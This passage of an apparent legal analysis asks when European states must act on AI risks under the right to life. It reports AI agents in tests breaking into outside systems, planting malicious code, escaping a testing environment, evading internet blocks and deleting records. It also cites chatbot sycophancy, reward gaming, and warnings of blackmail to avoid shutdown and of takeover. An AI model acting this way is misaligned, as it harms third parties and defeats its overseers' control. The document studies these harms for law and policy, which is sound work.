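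### Repetition, access and failed repairs

The number of deaths to expect from such break-ins can be written as

expected deaths per year = break-ins × share that reach a life-critical system × chance that such a break-in kills someone.

Take some invented figures. One developer's agents break into 20 outside systems a year, 2% of those systems are life-critical, and a break-in to a life-critical system has a 5% chance of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is

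20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02

per year, or one death in fifty years.

If the agents break in three times as often, the figure rises to 0.06. Repetition also makes it harder to blame an incident on bad luck. Mythos 5 has the worst published record here, because it tried to plant malicious code in public software in tests by two organisations. At AISI, it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. But those runs were not fully independent, because later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Faulty instructions in some runs also suggested that the task had no permitted solution.

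Access to hospitals or power supplies has a much larger effect. If half the systems the agents enter are life-critical, the expected number of deaths is

20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

per year, 25 times the original figure. This could happen if hospitals and electricity companies gave such agents routine access to their networks. An agent can also reach a system without aiming at it. Mythos 5 did not know that the security company existed until the company's scanner installed its package, and a hospital's software could install a malicious package in the same way. That makes the danger to life more plausible, but nobody could say in advance which patients were at risk.

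A failed repair mainly changes what a government can reasonably believe. Suppose a developer promises a repair that will cut break-ins from 20 a year to two. If the government has no reason to doubt the promise, waiting for the repair may be a sufficient response. If the repair fails, the risk is as high as before and the government has less reason to believe the next promise. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the day the company finished rebuilding the package service, and in September an agent found a different gap. After two such failures, a government should ask for independent tests of the next repair.

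### The same breach in a hospital

Suppose the agents had broken into the network of a public hospital in a Council of Europe state, looking for medical data to help them with a test. One agent now has administrator access to the servers that hold drug records and carry alarms from bedside monitors. The hospital's security staff discover it while it is still running, and nobody knows which company it belongs to.

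The risk to patients is real even if the agent has no aim of harming them. OpenAI's agents crashed the package service just by using it heavily, and Opus 4.7 deleted records in the system it attacked. In a hospital, a crash or a missing record could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose. Suppose that on each day the agent has a 10% chance of causing such a failure, and that a failure has a 5% chance of killing a patient. The daily chance of a death is

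0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 1 in 200. If the agent stays for a week, the chance is about 1 in 29.

The risk is also immediate because the agent is already inside the hospital's network and could cause a death without any further human decision, which an attack with a biological weapon would require. The people at risk are identifiable, since the hospital knows which patients are on its wards.

The state would struggle to deny that it knew, because the staff who found the agent work for a public hospital. If the developer had already emailed a warning to a government inbox, a court might date the state's knowledge from that email. A patient could die during a delay of 36 hours, as in Australia.

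The hospital would have to protect its patients before anyone dealt with the developer. It could post more staff at the bedsides, switch to paper drug charts and isolate the affected servers. Disconnecting the whole network at once might also endanger patients, so the Court would probably leave that choice to the people at the scene.

Meanwhile, the national cybersecurity agency should ask every major developer to check its running agents. The public learned whose agents were responsible five days after Hugging Face's announcement, which would be far too slow here. Once the agency finds the developer, it should demand that the company stop the run. Blocking the agent's internet address would not be enough, because the agent could relay its traffic through an account on another service, as OpenAI's agents did. The hospital would also have to cancel any stolen passwords, and the agency should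 warn other hospitals.

The operational duty would almost certainly arise on these facts. The state would have to do what it reasonably could to end the intrusion, which is a much narrower measure than withdrawing the model from all its users. The state might have to seek a complete halt to the model's use if the developer could not tell which of its agents was responsible, or if other agents were entering other hospitals and the developer's repairs kept failing.

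If the agent had stopped before anyone discovered it, the risk would be much less immediate. The state would still have to check for altered records and malicious code, since these could harm a patient later.

The state's legal position would be weakest if its own testing institute had been running the agent. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert, but its agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days. At the daily risk assumed here, an agent in a hospital's systems for three days would create about a 1 in 67 chance of a death. A court would ask why the institute had given the agent open internet access without watching it live.

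## Deaths linked to chatbot use

No one is known to have died because of the agents' break-ins, but families in North America have blamed deaths on chatbots or the companies that run them. Two of the best-known cases are a school shooting in Canada and a teenager's suicide in California. The European Convention binds neither Canada nor the United States, but Europeans use the same products, so a court in Europe could face very similar facts.

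### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 27 others in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself.

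OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, eight months before the attack, an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Staff considered whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so they made no report. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account and shared it with the police.

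Accounts differ on how the company reached its decision in June. Fortune (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Thirty people who were at the school sued OpenAI in September. They allege that its investigators saw a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that department took no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it.

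Before the attack, police had gone to the family's home several times and had detained Van Rootselaar under the Mental Health Act, CTV News reports. About two years earlier, they had also seized guns there and later returned them to the lawful owner. But according to Global News (2026), the police had never seized the two guns they believe she used in the attack.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

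O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June. It also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

OpenAI did not tell Global News exactly when it had changed the criteria. If it did so before 10 February, rechecking the accounts it had already banned might have led to a report in time. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI for such a review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year (Laura Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

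British Columbia wanted binding national rules with "clear reporting thresholds" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, with powers that DLA Piper (2026) describes as substantial. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says that chatbot services would have to take emergency measures in a crisis. According to To Do Canada, a general news site, they would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis. A company could presumably meet that requirement by publishing a high threshold. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill was still before Parliament on 19 October, the date of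 the Department of Justice Canada's statement on how it affects constitutional rights (*Bill C-34*, 2026).

British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Sharma says the company will not give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

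### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations were. Those systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025).

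OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). OpenAI filed the conversations under seal, but the family chose to keep only some of them secret, according to a December update from OpenAI (2025).

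The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* described the case as ongoing in March 2026, and no court is known to have decided since then whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. A San Francisco court is handling many similar suits together. In one of these suits, which Tech Justice Law supports, the plaintiffs blame another death on the design of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

### How close these facts come to Osman

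Both cases fit the *Osman* test much better than a possible biological attack does, because the danger centred on one known person. In Canada, that person was a user whose conversations about gun violence had worried the company enough to close her account, and in California it was a boy whose own life was at risk. If Adam told the chatbot about years of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI argues in its defence in the Raine case, that may weaken the claim that ChatGPT caused his death, but it strengthens the claim that someone reading the messages would have recognised the danger.

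The June 2025 review is the obvious candidate in Tumbler Ridge for the decisive stage that was missing in *Osman*, because trained staff reviewed the conversations and discussed whether to call the police. The attack came eight months later, a shorter gap than the year between the school's first meeting with the police and the shooting in *Osman*.

Two of the answers are less certain. OpenAI says the reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning, and a court trying to avoid hindsight would give that judgment some weight unless the plaintiffs prove their version. The conversations may also not have named any victims, though later judgments do not always require a named victim.

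The main obstacle is that Article 2 binds states, but it was OpenAI that had the knowledge. The RCMP had never seen the conversations, so it could not act on them.

### The time of risk in Hasani v. Sweden

A state that knows a great deal about a person's risk of suicide may still escape responsibility if its information is a few weeks old. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hasani v. Sweden* (2025) concerned A.H., a young Afghan asylum seeker who was losing his sight. He tried to kill himself in February 2017 and again in July, and in two asylum interviews he told officials that he would take his own life. In August the Migration Agency moved him to accommodation nearer his brother. On 18 September an official told him in person that the agency had refused his application, and he killed himself two days later.

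In suicide cases, the Court considers the history and severity of the person's mental health problems, earlier attempts, suicidal thoughts or threats, and signs of distress. Most of these factors applied to A.H., and the Court accepted that he had at times posed a real risk to his own life. But it focused on what the authorities knew "in the days preceding" the suicide. It saw no sign of distress in the month before his death or at the September meeting, so it found that an immediate risk had not been established and held, by four votes to three, that Sweden had not breached Article 2.

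The three dissenting judges thought the risk should have been obvious when the official delivered the refusal. The agency had not assessed A.H.'s mental state beforehand or offered him psychological support, and the judges found it hard to see how the majority could rule out an immediate risk without an assessment. Ismayilova (2025), in *Hasani v. Sweden*, makes the related criticism that suicidal feelings are often chronic and fluctuate, so the last few days are a poor guide to the risk. She notes that British courts ask whether a risk is "present and continuing".

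*Hasani* follows an older line of cases. In *Keenan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the Court held that the immediacy of a prisoner's suicide risk had varied with his condition. Garahan objects that this approach allows a present and ongoing danger not to count as immediate. Garahan explains that the Court takes a looser approach to domestic violence because the victims rely on others to protect them and the violence is unpredictable. Both reasons also apply to children at a school that someone has talked about attacking, so the looser approach could extend to threats like those in Tumbler Ridge, although Garahan proposes it only for mentally ill offenders.

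If a European police force had received a report about Van Rootselaar in June, a government could argue on the narrow reading that by February the report was too old to show an immediate risk. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on what the police did with the report. If they never visited her or checked whether she had access to guns, they would be partly responsible for the lack of recent warning signs, which is the dissenters' point about A.H. The majority's approach gives police less reason to make such checks.

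The strict test is easier to meet when a chatbot company promptly passes what it knows to the government. A user in crisis may write to a chatbot every day, and the messages can show whether the danger is growing. Sweden won its case largely because nobody had noticed any warning signs in the last month of A.H.'s life. A government could not use that defence if it had received a teenager's suicidal messages the evening they were sent.

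### When a company's knowledge counts against the state

The simplest case is when a company tells the police, because the state then knows of the risk. A contact point like the one OpenAI promised Canada would make it hard to argue that the warning was lost.

A company's knowledge may also count when the company works for the state. In *Hasani*, a private company ran the last accommodation under an agreement with the Migration Agency, and the Court still considered whether its staff had noticed signs of distress. By the same reasoning, if a public health service offered patients a counselling chatbot, a court could well treat the operator's alerts about a patient as information that the state had, or should have arranged to receive.

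ChatGPT has no such role for most of its users. A claimant would have to argue that the state ought to have known what OpenAI knew, and this argument is weak when it concerns a single user. The police cannot ask about a person they have no reason to suspect, and a duty to find out anyway would require monitoring everyone's private conversations, which would conflict with the right to private life in Article 8.

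The argument is stronger if the police already have a reason to request chatbot records. The RCMP knew of Van Rootselaar's mental health history and of guns in the house. If a European force had similar information while investigating a threat, and national law let it request chatbot records as it can request phone records, a court could ask why it had not requested them. Without that power, the force could say, as the London police did in *Osman*, that it could not have taken the step.

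### Whether the state must require companies to report threats

A law requiring chatbot companies to report threats would fall under the framework duty, because it would apply to every user before any particular danger appeared. Its purpose would be to get information to the authorities in time for them to perform the operational duty. If a company illegally failed to report a threat, the state still would not know about the user, and the complaint against the state would be about how well it enforced the law.

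Under Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly inform the police. It is less clear whether a chatbot that stores private conversations is a hosting service.

The case for a reporting law is that companies now decide for themselves whether to report signs of violence. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except people who profit from them. Since February 2026, no government has been able to claim not to know that a company may see signs of violence and not report them.

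Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prefers to make companies disclose more about how they handle such cases, because of the cost to privacy. That cost could be large. Imagine a country where 10 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning violence. An automated system catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then clear 95% of the false alarms but also dismiss 10% of the real cases. The police would receive

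81 real cases + 500 false alarms = 581 reports.

Only about one report in seven would concern someone who was planning violence. Police could probably check the 581 people reported, but they would question 500 of them about private conversations even though those people were not planning violence. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it would have persuaded to get help.

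According to Geist, OpenAI's standard in 2025 for reporting a user to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which is close to the wording of *Osman*. That is too high for a reporting rule. The company sees only the conversations, while the police may also know about guns, earlier threats or a history of detention. A report is useful mainly because it lets the police combine the two, and they lose that chance if companies report only when the messages alone make the danger plain.

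Article 2 probably does not require mandatory reporting, since states have some choice in how they protect life. But a state with no reporting rule, published standard or official channel would find it hard to defend its framework after a similar attack. A claimant would not have to prove that a report would have saved the victims. It is enough that the missing measure had a real prospect of changing the outcome, as the dissenters in *Hasani* explain, citing earlier judgments. Whether a report had that prospect would still be contested in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because the police had never seized the guns they believe Van Rootselaar used.

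When a user mentions suicide, reporting it to the police may be the wrong response. In *Hasani*, the Court stressed the personal autonomy of adults who refuse care, so a rule that sent officers to every adult who mentioned suicide would be hard to justify. For a 16-year-old, alerting a parent is a more obvious step, but it could endanger a child whose distress comes from home.

### Dangerous users and dangerous systems

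On the published facts, Tumbler Ridge is mainly a case about a dangerous user. The measures most likely to have helped, a report and a police visit, both concern one person. Taking ChatGPT offline would have done little about someone who was already thinking about violence. Some of the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, and if ChatGPT helped with the planning, the product would be partly at fault too. This is difficult to judge because so little is known about ChatGPT's replies.

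If the Raines' allegations are true, the danger came from how ChatGPT responds to people in despair. It would recur whenever another vulnerable user had a similar conversation, so protecting one teenager would not protect the others. The source of the danger would be known even though the next victim was not, as at the Ukrainian railway crossing in *Zayets*.

Faults in the system can be hard to separate from the user's conduct, because a chatbot's answers depend partly on what the user writes. One way to tell them apart is to have testers repeat the conversation while playing different distressed users. If the testers get the same harmful replies, the fault lies in the system. If they get those replies only after a long effort to defeat the safeguards, the user's conduct explains more of the outcome, although the safeguards may still be too weak for teenagers.

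### How many deaths would justify action against the product

Before the September filings, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to chatbot users. Most concerned ChatGPT. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the danger. The 30 suits filed on 2 September all concern one attack. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that they share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints are not eight independent findings.

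Counting deaths among users has a different problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in a country where 10 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. Even if the product has no effect on anyone,

10,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1,000

of its users will die by suicide in a year, and many may have mentioned their distress to it. If the chatbot raised the rate by 2%, it would cause 20 extra deaths a year. Over two years that is about as many people as died at Ümraniye. Yet chance alone moves a total of 1,000 up or down by about 32 (its square root) in a typical year, so nobody could see the extra deaths in the national figures.

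A court should therefore not wait for a particular number of deaths. Nobody had died in an explosion when the experts reported on the rubbish tip, and their explanation of how it could kill was enough to put the authorities on notice. Several deaths matter mainly because they may reveal a common cause. Records from three unconnected families that show the same pattern, such as a chatbot discouraging users from talking to relatives, would be better evidence than records from 30 families whose cases have only the product in common.

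The eight states allege several faults that could be common to many cases, including the imitation of human emotion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. They also accuse OpenAI of testing too little before release. In August 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI said GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance, and that it would strengthen safeguards for long conversations. This suggests that the company saw room for improvement in the same features that the plaintiffs blame, though it is not an admission that GPT-4o caused a death.

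The most persuasive evidence would combine those records with tests. If independent testers could reproduce the harmful replies in long conversations with simulated teenagers, and the replies became rare after the company changed the model, a government could hardly deny that the design was the cause. Internal documents in which staff warned of the problem would prove that the company knew about it, but the state's knowledge would date from when it received the documents or should have asked for them.

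With such evidence, the claim should not fail because many people are at risk. Ismayilova points to *Mahmut Kaya v. Turkey*, in which the Court found that the state should have recognised the threat to a doctor who was perhaps one of thousands in the same danger. Teenagers with suicidal thoughts who use a particular chatbot are a far narrower group than the population an epidemic could reach. The state would then have to ensure that the company corrected the fault. If the company could not or would not, there would be a case for withdrawing the model.

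The evidence would also have to concern a model that people still use. The Raines' claim is about conversations that ended in April 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its main models several times since. A court can award the family damages for what an old model did, but a government deciding whether to act against today's ChatGPT would need to know whether its current models have the same fault.

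## Warnings from developers and experts

Governments also hear warnings about AI, which in 2026 came from chief executives of AI companies, leading researchers and the United Nations' most senior human rights official, among others. A claimant could cite many such warnings, but most would do little to prove a real and immediate risk to life because they concern AI in general. Their value as evidence depends largely on how specific they are.

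| Kind of warning | What it identifies | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| General statement about AI and humanity | A technology | The risk is foreseeable |
| Forecast with a date | A technology and a period | The state has limited time to prepare |
| Statement about one model in its safety report | A system and its abilities or faults | The state was on notice about that system |
| Direct notice to a government of a present danger | A system, a current threat and often the people in danger | The state knew, and harm was near |

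### General statements and forecasts

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), he urged the countries that host AI development to agree on things the technology should never be allowed to do. He also wanted independent verification instead of companies' own reports. Türk named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but no particular model.

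Türk's most specific remark was that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment two months earlier, so a government could have identified which systems fitted part of that description. But Türk did not explain how such an escape would kill anyone. His speech is better evidence that the risk is foreseeable, and European governments had already heard similar warnings. The Next Web reports that more than 200 public figures had called for binding limits in September 2025, and that a UN scientific panel had since found that AI's capabilities were outpacing the understanding needed to govern it. These repeated warnings make it harder for a state to claim ignorance of the general problem, but they provide almost no evidence about any specific system.

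Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reports. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the scoring.

A predicted date does not make a danger immediate, even if it is only three years away. The methane at Ümraniye was already building up when the experts described it in 1991, whereas the systems that Christiano fears may not exist yet. A dated forecast is more useful under the framework duty, because a claimant can use it to argue that a law due in five years would come too late. Many forecasts also concern abilities rather than deaths. The plaintiffs in a California lawsuit against AI developers cite a Google DeepMind paper that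 describes it as plausible that AI will match human intelligence in most or all areas by 2030. A claimant relying on that forecast would still have to show how the ability would lead to anyone's death.

Taken literally, warnings of this kind describe a large risk to each person. An attack that killed 10,000 people in a country of 68 million would leave almost everyone alive, so each resident's risk was tiny in that example. A takeover might spare nobody. Suppose a court accepted that there was a 10% chance of one within three years, and that half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Each person's risk of dying would be

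0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05,

or 1 in 20. The claimant's problem would then be to prove these figures and connect them to a system. If the risk came equally from 20 models that various companies might build, each model would account for

0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025,

or 1 in 400. Even this assumes that halting one model would remove its share of the risk, when another company might build something similar a few months later. For warnings about extinction, the number of people in danger is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seems. The greater obstacle is that nobody can verify the 10% or say which model the danger would come from.

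### Warnings about one model

A developer's safety report describes what a specific system can do. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, for example, described the model's hacking abilities. Once officials have read such a report, or should have, the state is on notice about that model. The report may not prove that harm is near, since developers usually publish these reports to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

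A warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to classify. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also withhold new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

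The announcement suggests that Anthropic does not think its filters are good enough for more capable models. It would be little help to a claimant who wanted a government to halt a model already on sale, because it does not admit that those models are dangerous. It is more useful for arguing about what steps are reasonable, since a company that can delay its own training by six weeks would struggle to tell a government that a delay of that length was impossible.

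### Direct notice to a government

The strongest warning comes from someone who knows the facts and tells a responsible official about a current danger. Such a warning establishes when the state knew and may also identify the people at risk. The Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 came close to this standard because US officials learned of it while the model was on sale. OpenAI's September email to Services Australia was equally direct, but it described a breach that was already over and had threatened data rather than lives.

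A direct warning can still be too general. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, responded angrily to a warning about infrastructure such as hospitals and water systems. JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, said that big technology companies should not resist regulation and then "cry for help" over dangers they had helped to create. The complaint is fair, but it would not excuse a health ministry that ignored the warning. The ministry would need to ask which hospitals and software were exposed.

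### Whether a developer's warning deserves extra weight

Courts often give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom invent facts against their own interest. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated senior officials' statements as particularly good evidence when those statements acknowledged facts unfavourable to their own government. The Strasbourg Court has no fixed formula for weighing evidence, so it could reason the same way about a developer that calls its own product dangerous. This admission may put off customers, invite regulation and help people who sue the company.

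A warning can also make a product sound impressive. In 2015, before he became chief executive of OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) gives the rest of the remark, which might have encouraged an investor: "In the meantime, there will be great companies created."

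Companies can also profit from caution. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have brought an antitrust suit over a public agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google to "pace the frontier". The users argue that the companies are illegally limiting competition by slowing down together. If every leading company slows down, each spends less on competing and keeps its position. A delay by one company while its rivals carry on is more convincing evidence of concern, because that company bears the cost alone.

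In a 10 November amendment to the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Companies disclose such risks partly to protect themselves from later complaints by investors that they were not warned, so the statement deserves less weight than a voluntary admission. It deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast, however, because false statements in such a filing can bring legal liability.

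A simple calculation shows why the cost of a warning matters. Suppose that 5% of new models are seriously dangerous and that developers warn about 90% of those. If warnings also make good publicity, developers might warn about 60% of the harmless models as well. The chance that a model with a warning is dangerous would then be

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.07,

hardly more than the 5% that a government would have assumed without any warning. If warnings are expensive, so that developers give them for only 5% of harmless models, the chance rises to 0.49. These are invented figures, but they suggest that a court should ask what the company gave up by speaking. A chief executive who says that AI in general may destroy civilisation spreads the damage across the industry. One who says that the company's own model has a fault, and withdraws it, pays much more.

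A developer's motive for issuing a warning matters less when the question is whether the state was on notice, because even a boastful warning gives a government something to check. Motive matters mainly when the warning is a claimant's only evidence that the danger is real.

### The California lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading American companies from building more capable AI. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

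The claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs use breaches of other laws to show that a practice is unlawful. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs object to:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
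- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Public nuisance covers harm to a community, so unlike the Osmans, they do not have to name a person whose life is in danger. But a private plaintiff under the statute must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

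Company leaders' warnings take up much of the introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark, Amodei's estimate last year of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk's 2023 reference to "civilization destruction". None of these statements names a system, and some are a decade old. They would prove little under the five questions in *Osman* beyond foreseeability, but they make it awkward for the companies to call the plaintiffs' fears absurd.

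The incidents in the complaint are better evidence. The plaintiffs cite the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote counts from Georgia. These show systems acting outside their developers' control. None is known to have endangered a life, so a claimant under Article 2 would still have to show a real and immediate risk to life.

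The plaintiffs want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct the research that leads to such systems. Models already on sale could stay on sale, even if one were helping criminals attack hospitals, whereas a claim under Article 2 would start with that model. A judge would also need a way to decide whether a new model that was better at chemistry but worse at hacking was "more capable".

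Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but doubts that it justifies the injunction the plaintiffs seek. He argues that they tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, although people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. The comparison is imperfect because regulators test aircraft and medicines before the public uses them. But he is right that proof of a serious risk does not by itself give a court the power to suspend a whole field of research.

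Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately reply, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Neither is known to have happened by early December. The companies might point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September. It asks developers to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timetable or penalty.

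Two other sets of plaintiffs want limits on OpenAI alone. Florida sued the company in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings". Florida is using the warnings to prove what a company knew, much as a claimant in Strasbourg would use them to prove what a state knew. According to Claims Journal, Florida also asked the judge in September to stop OpenAI's work on new models unless outsiders oversee it. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

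An OpenAI spokesperson replied to Florida that safety policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". Although this is a reasonable answer to a complaint about risks that all developers share, it would not adequately address evidence that one company's model had a fault the others lacked.

None of these cases would bind a European court. But if a California judge heard the evidence and found that a particular system was beyond its developer's control, that finding would put European governments on notice in a way that the present allegations do not.

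### The argument from precaution

The California plaintiffs had to frame their fears as business-law claims, but a European claimant might argue that the right to life already obliges states to act on uncertain dangers from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, makes this argument most fully. They accept that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that states must regulate it because the harm could be irreversible and the probability is not zero.

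The argument begins with the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that lacking full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The professors contend that this has become a general principle of international law that extends to other existential risks.

They then argue that precaution can be a duty as well as a justification. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must exercise due diligence when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), a case about industrial pollution, the Strasbourg Court relied on precaution when it found that Romania had failed to assess the risks seriously and to inform the public. That judgment concerned Article 8 rather than the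 right to life.

Under the right to life, states must protect people from private companies and natural hazards as well as from their own agents, so this duty should apply whether the threat comes from a developer or from an AI that has escaped human control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36, as saying that states cannot wait until "the very last minute" and must deal with the causes of a violation.

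Critics of precaution reply that AI's benefits are certain and its catastrophic risks speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. In response, the professors cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. His position answers McGinnis on whether to regulate at all, but it doesn't settle how much regulation is enough, and Sunstein still wants governments to choose the cheapest measures that work.

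The Strasbourg cases support the argument less than the professors suggest. The professors cite *Öneryıldız* among judgments that protect people from dangerous activities whose threat to life "had yet to materialize". But in that case people had already died at Ümraniye, and the Court found that the risk had been immediate before the deaths. The judgment supports a duty to regulate dangerous activities in advance, but only as part of the framework duty.

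### A duty to regulate or a duty to halt

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes the framework duty in its account of what states must do. It says a state must keep assessing the risks of AI and must license and supervise it, as the Strasbourg Court already expects for inherently dangerous industries. The state must also provide remedies, hold those at fault to account and make the people involved take practical protective measures. States may choose how to meet these duties. The paper does not list a duty to withdraw a particular model, and it leaves the form of regulation to later research.

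The professors come closest to supporting a halt elsewhere in the article, where they discuss reversing the burden of proof. Developers know most about their products, so it seems logical to make them prove that a product is safe. The professors conclude that states should not authorise AI products for sale until the potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They concede that this version of precaution lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden on the basis of precaution in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010).

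Even if a court adopted the rule, it would be too broad for a claimant who wanted to stop only one model. Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so the rule would bar every developer from selling one. It would give a court no reason to stop Fable 5 and leave a competitor's model online.

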